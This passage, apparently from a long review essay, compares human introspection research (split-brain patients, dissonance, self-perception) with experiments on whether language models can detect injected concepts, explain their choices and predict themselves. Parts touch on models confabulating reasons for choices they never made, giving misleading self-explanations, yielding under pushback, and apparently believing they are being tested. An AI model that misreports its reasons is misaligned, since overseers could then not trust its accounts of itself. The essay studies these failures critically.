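Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses were "apple". The next most common, "dog", made up 6%. "Apple" seems to be Qwen's stock example of a word. When told to name a word, with no injection, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%. This doesn't explain Llama's guesses. Llama gave "apple" a probability of 0.01% in the same test, but "apple" was still its most common wrong answer.

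Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a likely answer. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their judgments from common beliefs. They say the models' wrong guesses should be related to the concept if the models had partial information about it.

The wrong guesses are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The model that graded the answers had instructions to be very lenient and to count anything in the "same semantic neighborhood" as correct. If the concept was lightning, for example, "weather" counted as correct. Most related guesses were therefore graded correct, so the wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. The lenient grading also makes the low rates of correct naming more striking.

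Their other experiments give better evidence that detection and naming are separate:

- When they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer, it reported a thought almost as often, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Much of the correct naming seems to come from the injection pushing the model's words towards the concept as it writes.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones took longer, about 43 words on average at one layer, as if the injection needed time to overcome the stock answer.
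- When they prefilled the concept as the model's reply before asking the question, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the models never reported a thought, even though an unexplained word was sitting in their own earlier reply.

### Does an injection just make a model say yes?

Neither model reported a thought in trials without an injection, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These results are compatible with false-alarm rates of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama. An injection might also make a model more likely to say yes to any question.

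Lederman and Mahowald first tested this with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. They asked each model each question 750 times with an injection. On most questions that a model normally answered "no", it almost never switched to "yes". The main exception for Qwen was whether it had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

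Odder questions in the same format as the main experiment produced many more false answers. Qwen was told that on half the trials it would be given the sensation of having hands, and was then asked if it had hands it could feel. At one setting, it said yes 29% of the time, and it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked at the same setting if Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At many layers, Qwen and Llama said yes as often when asked if *another* model had received an injection as when asked about themselves, although they had no evidence about the other model.

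Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where the models said yes more often about themselves than about another model. At those layers, Qwen's detection rates were also higher than the rates for hands and cows. They first took the gap between self and other as evidence of direct access to internal states, but later lost confidence in this. The question about another model came in a much longer prompt, and when they asked Qwen about itself in a similarly long prompt, its detection rate at the early layers fell too. When they used a short prompt to ask about another model, the gap shrank but often remained.

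These controls suggest that the models detect some injections, but that many of the "yes" answers behind the highest detection rates reflect only a greater tendency to answer yes. The answers can also understate detection. When the models answered no, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without an injection, but later layers suppressed that answer.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of suppression in a smaller Qwen model, and its results count against the claim that models don't know what was injected. The researchers injected a concept during the first part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it, so the injection could not directly push the answer towards the concept. With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they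 added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

They also gave the model a list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the most favourable prompt, its activations near the final layer pointed to "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was correct, to "death" 89% of the time, and never to "cats" or "bread". Choosing from a short list is easier than naming a concept unaided, and these figures come from inside the model, before the last layers weakened the signal. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist and make its name more likely without the model recognising the injection. So at least one model retains information about what was injected, but it is unclear whether the model uses that information to report on itself.

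### How close is the comparison?

The patient with the shovel and the model with the word "bread" both had to explain something they appeared to have done. In each case, the system giving the explanation had no access to the real cause, which was a snow scene for the patient and Lindsey's typing for the model. Each system gave a reason that would make sense if it had made the choice itself.

Qwen's "apple" is less like the patient's answer. The chicken shed connected the shovel to the claw, which the speaking hemisphere had seen. "Apple" doesn't connect anything, and Qwen gave it for hundreds of unrelated concepts, so it is closer to a stock guess than to an interpretation of the evidence.

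The two cases also differ in how information reaches the answer. The operation cut the main connection through which the patient's left hemisphere would have learned about the snow, so the patient's explanation left out the true cause. Nothing comparable was cut in the model. Lindsey's injection planted evidence for the word in the model's earlier computation, and the model changed its answer to accept the word because it could still draw on that computation.

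The model also had no internal cause to report. The snow scene was in the patient's brain and guided the patient's hand, but a researcher typed the word "bread" into the model's reply. If the model fails to say so, it has drawn a wrong conclusion about the conversation, but it hasn't overlooked a decision process of its own.

A closer copy of the split-brain trial would start with a choice the model really made. Researchers could give the model a hint that changed its answer, block its later computation from using anything derived from the hint, and then ask for its reasons. If the model confidently gave a reason instead of saying that it didn't know, it would be in much the same position as the patient. Comparing its explanations with and without the block would also show whether it normally uses information from the hint to explain itself.

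### Tools that put activations into words

If models can't always describe their own states, researchers could try to translate the activations directly. Anthropic researchers did this in 2026 with *natural language autoencoders*, which use two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short English description of it. The reconstructor tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the recreated activation is close to the original.

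For an original activation *h* and a reconstruction *ĥ*, the score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a system that always returned the average would score 0. The tools built for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that this score doesn't test whether the description is a true explanation. Suppose the verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it reflects a decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the second claim, about what the activation is for, could be false without lowering the score.

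Šekrst and Geld compare such a tool, the verbalizer, with the interpreter. They retell the shovel trial alongside the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that we learn what we think by interpreting our own behaviour and sensations, much as we interpret other people. They write that the verbalizer is "this picture constructed as a machine". It is a language model first trained on summaries written by another language model, and it has to interpret a single activation after the fact.

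The comparison fits the verbalizer's claims about an activation's purpose better than its claims about content. The patient's left hemisphere received no information about the snow scene, whereas the verbalizer receives the activation but has to guess what it makes the model do.

The tool's developers used other checks besides the score. In one test, the tool described Claude as planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, calculated how this altered the reconstructed activation, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The developers acknowledge that the descriptions contain invented details, and recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other methods.

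Šekrst and Geld accept that the rhyme test shows the activation affects the model's choice of word. They propose checking claims about purpose in a similar way, by editing the claim, applying the resulting change to the model, and seeing whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This is a form of counterfactual test, which a false explanation could fail.

A behavioural test is less useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour. The developers found descriptions saying that Claude believed it was being tested, even when Claude hadn't mentioned this. When they made the prompts more realistic, these descriptions became less common, as expected if Claude had this belief. But they would also become less common if the activation only encoded that a prompt looked artificial and the verbalizer added the belief.

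## Do people and models infer their attitudes from what they have just done?

When Strandberg and colleagues tricked people into accepting a political answer they had never given, many still held the new opinion a week later. Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s, could explain this. According to the theory, people partly infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an observer would. In one of Bem's examples, a man wonders whether he likes brown bread and concludes that he must, because he is always eating it.

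Nisbett and Wilson doubted only that people know what causes their attitudes, while Bem also doubted that people always know the attitudes themselves. He argued that when people's feelings about something are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as an outside observer and have to work out what they think from what they do.

### One dollar or twenty

Bem offered his theory as an alternative to *cognitive dissonance*, Leon Festinger's idea that people feel discomfort when their beliefs and actions conflict and relieve it by changing one or the other. Both theories can explain the same famous experiment.

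In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter of a turn at a time. They then paid some students $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group told no lie. When an interviewer later asked the students what they thought of the tasks, those who had lied for $1 rated them highest.

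Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, so the lie causes little discomfort. A dollar isn't a good enough reason, so students who lied for a dollar felt better if they decided the tasks hadn't been so bad.

Bem's explanation doesn't require the students to have felt any discomfort. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $20 learns nothing about what they think of it, but can infer that someone who praises it for $1 probably means it. If the students judged themselves the same way, they would reach the same conclusion. To test this, Bem played 75 other students a tape describing one participant's session and asked them to estimate how much he had liked the tasks. Each heard about only one of the three conditions. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from −5 to +5.

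| Condition | Participants' own ratings | Observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No lie | −0.45 | −1.56 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 | +0.52 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 | −1.96 |

The observers guessed too low in every condition, but their guesses, like the participants' own ratings, were by far the highest for the person who had lied for $1. So the participants' ratings are not evidence that anything happened inside them that an observer could not have inferred.

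Agreement between the observers and the participants doesn't prove that they reasoned alike. Critics soon objected that observers could assume that a man who praised the tasks for a dollar had liked them from the start. The participants had just spent an hour bored by the tasks, so they should have known that they hadn't liked them.

Discomfort also appears to play a part. In *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), Zanna and Cooper gave people a dummy pill before they wrote an essay against their own views. Those who expected the pill to make them tense, and so could blame any discomfort on it, did not show the usual change of attitude. If people inferred their attitudes only from their behaviour, their expectations about the pill should have made no difference.

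Fazio and colleagues suggested in 1977 that self-perception and dissonance theory apply to different cases. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* summarises the compromise as self-perception better describing cases where people's feelings are vague, and dissonance describing cases where their actions clearly contradict their beliefs. The peg-turning lie would then be a case of dissonance. The altered political answers may be closer to self-perception, since people mostly accepted them on questions where they had been unsure.

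The theories are hard to tell apart by their results alone. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 model play participants in three classic experiments, including the boring-task one. Before each action, the model worked through a series of questions based on one of the theories. In Festinger's version, it looked for conflicts among the character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, while in Bem's it worked through three questions that the character asked about itself. Both versions reproduced the classic results, as did a third based on Elliot Aronson's theory that only threats to a person's self-image matter. However, the researchers had adjusted the scenes by hand until the results were stable, so the simulations show that each theory can produce the pattern, but not which one people follow.

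### Does it matter whether people choose?

In many later experiments, participants wrote an essay instead of telling a lie. They argued for a position they opposed, and researchers then measured whether their attitude had moved towards it. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* reports one experiment in which people became more favourable to a proposal after writing in support of it, with an effect size of *d* = 0.55. (*d* is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect.) A week later, the effect size was still 0.50.

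Both theories predict that people will shift their attitudes more if they feel free to refuse. An essay written under orders creates little conflict, because the writer can blame whoever gave the order. For the same reason, an observer would learn little about the writer's opinions from it.

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (led by Vaidis and Sleegers, 2024) reports a test of this prediction in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Each of the 4,898 participants wrote either an essay against their own view with a strong reminder that they were free to choose, the same kind of essay with little choice, or an essay on a neutral topic. Arguing against their own view changed people's attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay, but attitudes did not differ significantly between the high-choice and low-choice groups.

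This is as much a problem for Bem as for Festinger. It fits better with a third explanation, that writing an essay makes people think of arguments for the other side, and some of these arguments persuade them no matter who chose the topic. Festinger and Carlsmith started from two studies by Janis and King, in which people's private opinions moved towards positions that the researchers had made them defend.

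Defenders of dissonance theory can reply that the instructions didn't make people *feel* free or forced. In the same data, participants who argued against their own view shifted their attitudes only if they reported having a lot of freedom. But the researchers could not assign this feeling at random. Someone who found the opposing position fairly reasonable might both feel less pressured into defending it and rate it more favourably afterwards, even if the feeling of freedom had no effect on the rating.

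### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, ran the essay experiment on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. They asked it to write a positive or a negative essay about Vladimir Putin or, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution in statistics. They then asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales, including one for the quality of his leadership, and presented this as an unrelated task. They told it to ignore the essay and rely on its "broad knowledge of Putin and the world". They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not affect the next.

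In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved in the direction of the essay. Compared with the control, the effect was *d* = 2.2 for positive essays and *d* = 1.8 for negative ones.

The second study, with 900 conversations, tested the effect of choice. In half of them, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular kind of essay. In the other half, they told it that it could "freely choose", but that they already had plenty of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table gives the average rating of Putin in each condition, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

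| Essay | Ordered | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Negative | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the positive and negative conditions was 1.76 when the model had no choice and 2.32 when it supposedly had one. Choice made the gap about a third larger, but most of the gap appeared even without choice.

Lehr and colleagues checked whether the effect of choice arose because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it was free to choose, and was then more persuaded by reading them. They had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the 600 essays about Putin for quality and positivity. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect. They conclude that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, though they stress that this is probably mimicry and does not imply consciousness.

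They also describe the effects as much larger than those in people. The gap between the positive-essay and negative-essay groups was *d* = 3.2 without choice and 4.2 with it. But *d* depends on how much the ratings vary within each group, and repeated runs of one model probably vary much less than the opinions of different people. A modest change in the ratings would then produce a very large *d*, so these figures don't show that GPT-4o's attitudes moved further than a person's would.

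It is also doubtful that the effect of choice is humanlike, since Vaidis and Sleegers found no such effect in nearly 5,000 people. Lehr and colleagues consider the large shift under orders untypical of people, but the replication suggests that this shift is typical and the effect of choice is not. GPT-4o behaved more like the participants described in psychology textbooks than like those in the largest recent test. It may have learned this pattern from the many descriptions in its training text, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

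### Is the model just continuing the text?

A simpler explanation for the shift is that a high rating is a more likely continuation of a conversation that contains a glowing essay. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain why the ratings moved even when the model was told to write the essay. They argue that it can't explain the effect of choice, because the essay is in the text whether or not the model had a choice.

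Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, reply that the offer of a choice is part of the text. Small changes in wording can have large and unexpected effects on a model's output, and Lehr and colleagues have not shown that this effect is any different. The two instructions also differ in more than whether they offer a choice. For instance, one includes the researchers' reason for needing a particular essay, while the other is only a demand for it. Testing several wordings of each instruction would make it easier to tell whether the choice caused the effect.

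Cummins and colleagues also repeated the first study in three ways, comparing essays that the model wrote with essays that the user pasted in. They used the ordinary chat window, a direct connection to the model, and a single block of text with labels marking each part as the user's or the model's. In every version, the ratings followed the essay, whether the model or the user had supplied it.

This is good evidence that the model's ratings can shift even if it didn't write the essay, but weaker evidence that authorship makes no difference. People can also change their minds after reading someone else's essay, and that doesn't rule out an additional effect of writing one. Cummins and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison between choice and no choice, which was Lehr and colleagues' main evidence for a sense of self. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr and colleagues say that new data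 "invalidate" the critics' claim, and reject the charge that they had treated the model as human.

A one-sided text doesn't always shift a model's later ratings in the text's direction. In Matyas and colleagues' simulations, Gemma 2 showed no change of attitude in any experiment when it played the participants without the theory-based questions. The set-up was very different from that of the Putin experiments, but the result suggests that the effect depends on the model and on what the text contains.

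### A secret choice that was never made

The Putin experiments don't show how much a model relies on the visible record, because GPT-4o had already learned a lot about Putin in training. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) studied a case in which the model had only that record to report.

Shkolnikov gave ten numbered options to two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and told each to secretly choose one and reply only "DONE". After some further questions, Shkolnikov asked each model which option it had chosen. The answers were spread across the ten options.

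The models had not made a choice that they could later reveal. The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model's internal state was the same too. If one run ends in "3" and another in "7", the difference comes from randomly sampling the answer, not from an earlier choice. If a model had favoured the same option in every run, we could loosely call that a choice, but then the answers wouldn't have been so spread out.

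The models reliably kept to a secret choice once there was one. When Shkolnikov stated a secret choice in the prompt, the models later gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov instead had the program pick an answer at random and left it in the conversation, the models' later preference followed that answer about 99% of the time.

When asked why it had chosen an option, the model also gave a reason for whichever one the random pick had produced. That reason might describe why the model leaned towards the option, but it can't explain why this run produced that option and another didn't. Shkolnikov scored only which option an explanation named, so the experiment doesn't show how convincing the reasons were. In another condition, the prompt gave both a secret choice and the reason for it, which was that the option was even-numbered. The models repeated that reason, so they can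 report a reason correctly when the text contains one.

This is the clearest case of something like Bem's theory in a model. The model infers the choice attributed to it from the conversation, as an outside observer would, and then gives a reason that fits. Anyone else with the same transcript could explain the choice equally well, so the model's reports are not evidence of privileged access.

The comparison with people is limited, because a person who agrees to think of a number usually does think of one. A model that reasons before it replies could do something similar by writing the number in its chain of thought, as long as the chat program keeps that text. The argument also doesn't mean that a model can report only what is written down, because Lindsey's concept injections changed whether Claude accepted a word as its own while the text stayed the same.

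### Does it matter whose answer it was?

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that models give an earlier answer different weight depending on whether it came from the model itself or from another model of similar ability. If models only inferred things from the text in front of them, the weight should be about the same in both cases. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model.

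1. The model answered a question with two options, such as which of two latitudes was right for a certain city.
2. A second message either left this answer visible or replaced it with "xx".
3. The message also passed on advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.
4. The model gave its final answer.

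The model changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, the model never changed a visible answer. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even though the answer contained no new information. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview had a similar bias.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested three explanations for the bias.

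- **Copying.** The model might repeat a visible answer without reconsidering the question. So the researchers asked which of two numbers was even, and replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answer, so it was evidently still reading the question.
- **Text outweighing memory.** The visible answer might win because it is in the conversation, while the facts about cities have to come from training. So the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. The bias remained, with the model changing 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones.
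- **Any earlier answer.** The model might favour whatever answer came first. So the researchers told it that the earlier answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, with changes in 33.2% of visible cases and 31.3% of hidden ones.

The last result is the best evidence that it matters whether the model takes the earlier answer to be its own. The result is hard to explain as sensible inference, since a similar model's answer should be about as informative as the model's own, or as mere continuation of the text, since the earlier answer was there either way. But it is one experiment on a small model, and telling the model that the answer was someone else's also changed the wording of the prompt.

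This is consistent with Cummins and colleagues' finding that an essay shifts ratings no matter who wrote it. An essay about Putin contains claims and praise that can influence whatever follows. A one-letter answer contains nothing persuasive except the fact that someone chose it, so its effect would plausibly depend more on who chose it.

The models weren't simply stubborn, either. Suppose a model is 80% confident in an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time prefers the other one. If *p* is the model's confidence and *a* is the adviser's accuracy, the confidence should fall to

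*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*] = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%.

The model should therefore keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, that would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with the model had almost exactly the effect it should have had. The combination may help explain why most of the models in Wu's experiment corrected a calm misstatement about their choice but abandoned the choice when the user objected to it.

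Which answer counts as the model's own still depends on the record. In the even-number test, the model kept a planted answer about a quarter of the time, even though it had never given that answer and could easily see it was wrong. The advice may account for some of this. The model has no obvious way to recognize a planted answer except by noticing that it would not have given it. The label "yours" is then more visible text, which the model treats differently from the label "another model's".

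People depend on such labels too. Kumaran and colleagues compare their result with work by Henkel and Mather (2007), who found that people have more favorable memories of the option they *believe* they chose, even when they actually chose the other one.

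## How accurate can self-explanations be, and does training improve them?

Most of the experiments described so far looked for false explanations. Two studies from 2025 instead measured how accurate explanations are, one in people and one in language models. The psychologist Adam Morris worked on both, and they use much the same method. A person or model makes many choices and then reports how much each feature of the options mattered. The researchers compare these reports with estimates, based on the choices, of how much each feature influenced them.

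### Two flats and three attributes

Suppose Ana is choosing between two flats, each scored from 0 to 1 on size, quiet and natural light. If she decides by a weighted sum, she multiplies each score by the weight she gives that attribute, adds up the results and takes the flat with the higher total.

| | Size | Quiet | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's weights | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Flat A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
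| Flat B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

Ana takes flat A. If her weights for size and quiet had been swapped, flat B would have scored 0.72 and flat A 0.44.

A single choice reveals little, because many sets of weights would lead her to flat A. Over dozens of choices between different flats, fewer and fewer sets of weights fit what she does. Researchers can find the best-fitting set with logistic regression, which assumes that the probability of choosing A is

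1 / (1 + exp(−*S*)),

where *S* is A's total minus B's. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%, and it rises as A's lead grows.

The researchers then ask Ana how much each attribute mattered to her. If she says 50, 40 and 10 out of 100, her answers have a correlation of 0.92 with her real weights. If she says 20, 70 and 10, the correlation is only 0.04.

Even 0.92 leaves room for mistakes. Someone who believed Ana's first report would expect her to choose flat B, by 0.62 to 0.58.

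### How well do people know their own weights?

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 1,144 people in five studies. In three of the studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The homes were imaginary, but people who chose between films had to watch the trailer for one of their picks.

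The correlations, calculated separately for each person, averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

People also said *how* they had decided, for example whether they had weighed every attribute or gone by one decisive attribute. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with 17% by chance. Only 40% of people had used a full weighted sum like Ana's. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone did, so they may have marked some accurate reports as wrong.

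These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted a figure as high as 0.80.

In the other two studies, each observer saw all of one person's choices and tried to infer that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. This is a harder test of self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson's, because the observers knew exactly what the person had chosen. It also compares individuals, whereas the job-applicant experiment compared only group averages.

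The people who made the choices evidently knew something the observers didn't, but they may not have learned it by introspection. Someone who sleeps badly, for example, could infer that they cared about quiet. Morris and colleagues looked for signs of such inference and found none. People with more experience of renting homes or watching films were no more accurate. Observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging, although demographic similarity is a poor guide to how well someone sleeps.

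These results are compatible with the stocking and word-pair findings. Everything the researchers measured was in a table in front of the participants, and many participants followed a rule simple enough to put into words. Ericsson and Simon would expect accurate reports in those conditions. The study didn't test whether people knew about influences outside the table, such as which home appeared first. People may be good at reporting how heavily they weighed the factors they considered but bad at noticing other influences.

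Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so a person's confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to whether their explanation is accurate.

### Giving a model new preferences

If a model says it prefers a bright flat to a dark one, it might only be repeating what most people prefer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models random preferences through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples.

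1. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators.
2. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and +100. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights themselves never appeared in the examples.
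4. They had the models make new choices for each character and estimated the weights that the models were using. These correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked.
5. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report only the weights. The models could not see any of their earlier choices.

They then fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

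| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's guesses at the new weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the new preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not taught, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The near-zero figures come from the original models, which never had the new preferences, so they don't mean that untrained models have no self-knowledge. They confirm that common sense didn't help in guessing the new preferences.

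The models had therefore learned something from examples of choices and could later state it as numbers. But they may not have been observing how they choose. The examples may have taught them a way of choosing and, as a side effect, a separate tendency to describe themselves correctly. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspected.

The last two rows show how far the training generalised. The researchers tested the models on 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. The improvement is large, but common sense could help here, because a model might use the same general knowledge of what such a man would like both to choose a cereal and to report his weights. Another model might have guessed the weights just as well, but the researchers didn't test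 this.

### Why the two studies' numbers can't be ranked

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that models can explain themselves about as accurately as people, since their trained models' correlations of about 0.75 are similar to the 0.80 found in people. The figures support neither this conclusion nor the claim that people are slightly better.

The human and model correlations were calculated differently. The human figure is an average of separate correlations, each based on one person's nine weights. For the models, the researchers pooled 500 weights from 100 characters and calculated one correlation. The two methods could give quite different results on the same data.

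Each figure also has its own source of easy credit. Many people could score 1.0 by naming a single attribute. The models' weights were as likely to be negative as positive, so a model could do well just by knowing which direction each one went. If the weights are spread evenly from −100 to +100, a model that reported +1 for everything it liked and −1 for everything it disliked would have a correlation of

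average size of a weight / standard deviation of the weights = 50 / 57.7 ≈ 0.87.

A correlation of 0.75 therefore doesn't require any knowledge of *how much* each attribute matters.

The conditions also differed. People had just made 100 choices according to their own tastes and had received no training in reporting them. The models were reporting tastes that researchers had given them, with no earlier choices in view, and reached 0.75 only after training on correct answers. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to give people and models the same choices, score their reports the same way and include observers for both.

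### Knowing what matters but not where the line is

Someone may know which features matter to a decision without knowing how much those features would have to change to reverse it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3, knew how much change would be needed.

The models made simple predictions, such as whether someone had heart disease given their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of values they allowed, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model to alter a case so that it would give the opposite answer, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation.

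The models nearly always reversed their answer, but they usually changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to alter a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed in 46% of cases. Such an extreme change doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

When the researchers asked for the *smallest* change that would reverse the answer, the models usually changed too little. In a task about predicting people's incomes, the share of changes that reversed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. The models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time, averaged over all models and tasks. A doctor who relied on such an answer might lower a patient's blood pressure to the level the model had named, and the model might still predict heart disease.

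Unstable answers don't explain these failures. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of the changes that had failed before still failed under every wording. They didn't test people, who may be no better at this. Many doctors, for example, would struggle to name the exact blood pressure at which they would change their minds.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results. They measured how much a model's explanations help a second model predict the first one's answers, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Every model's explanations helped, achieving 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. The explanations helped most with predictions about diabetes (43%) and least with moral dilemmas (6%).

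These results don't conflict with the models' poor ability to identify exact boundaries. If Ana says size matters most to her, we can predict most of her choices, even though her reported weights would give the wrong prediction for flats A and B.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictor models guessed wrong after reading them. The rate was about 6–9% for the larger models and 13–15% for two very small ones. Randomness in the models' answers probably accounts for some of these cases.

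In the income task, highly misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that many misleading explanations come from difficulty in describing how ordinary facts combine, rather than from a tendency to hide prejudice. It doesn't rule out the unverbalized biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because biases of a few percentage points would barely affect these rates.

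### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

In the same study, self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models. The advantage was smallest for Google's Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. Since even these models had some advantage, access to a private chain of thought can't explain all of it.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a much larger advantage on a narrower task. They asked models questions such as "if you had to complete this sentence, what would be the second character of your output?" The models had to answer without first writing out the completion or any reasoning. Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

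The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour and *cross-trained* GPT-4o, meaning they trained it on Llama's behaviour instead of its own. On new kinds of question, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Although GPT-4o is the more capable model, more examples never raised its score above about 35%. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o.

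Another experiment makes it less likely that the models had only memorised facts about themselves. The researchers took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it to imitate some of Claude's answers. Where its behaviour changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although they had not retrained it to predict itself.

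Binder and colleagues suggest that a model does this by *self-simulation*, working out internally what it would write and then reading off its second character. That would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. A model can probably work out its next word in a single step, but not a whole story.

Self-simulation gives a model information about what it would do, which is different from knowing why. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that self-simulation counts as privileged access but not as introspection in a strong sense, because the model is only running its usual process and doesn't need to represent that process.

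The advantage also disappeared on the question closest to self-explanation, which was whether Llama would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?" After the researchers gave both models the same training on this question, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) question whether even the main result requires privileged access. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model may predict itself best simply because no other model is as similar to it. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared models with near-copies of themselves.

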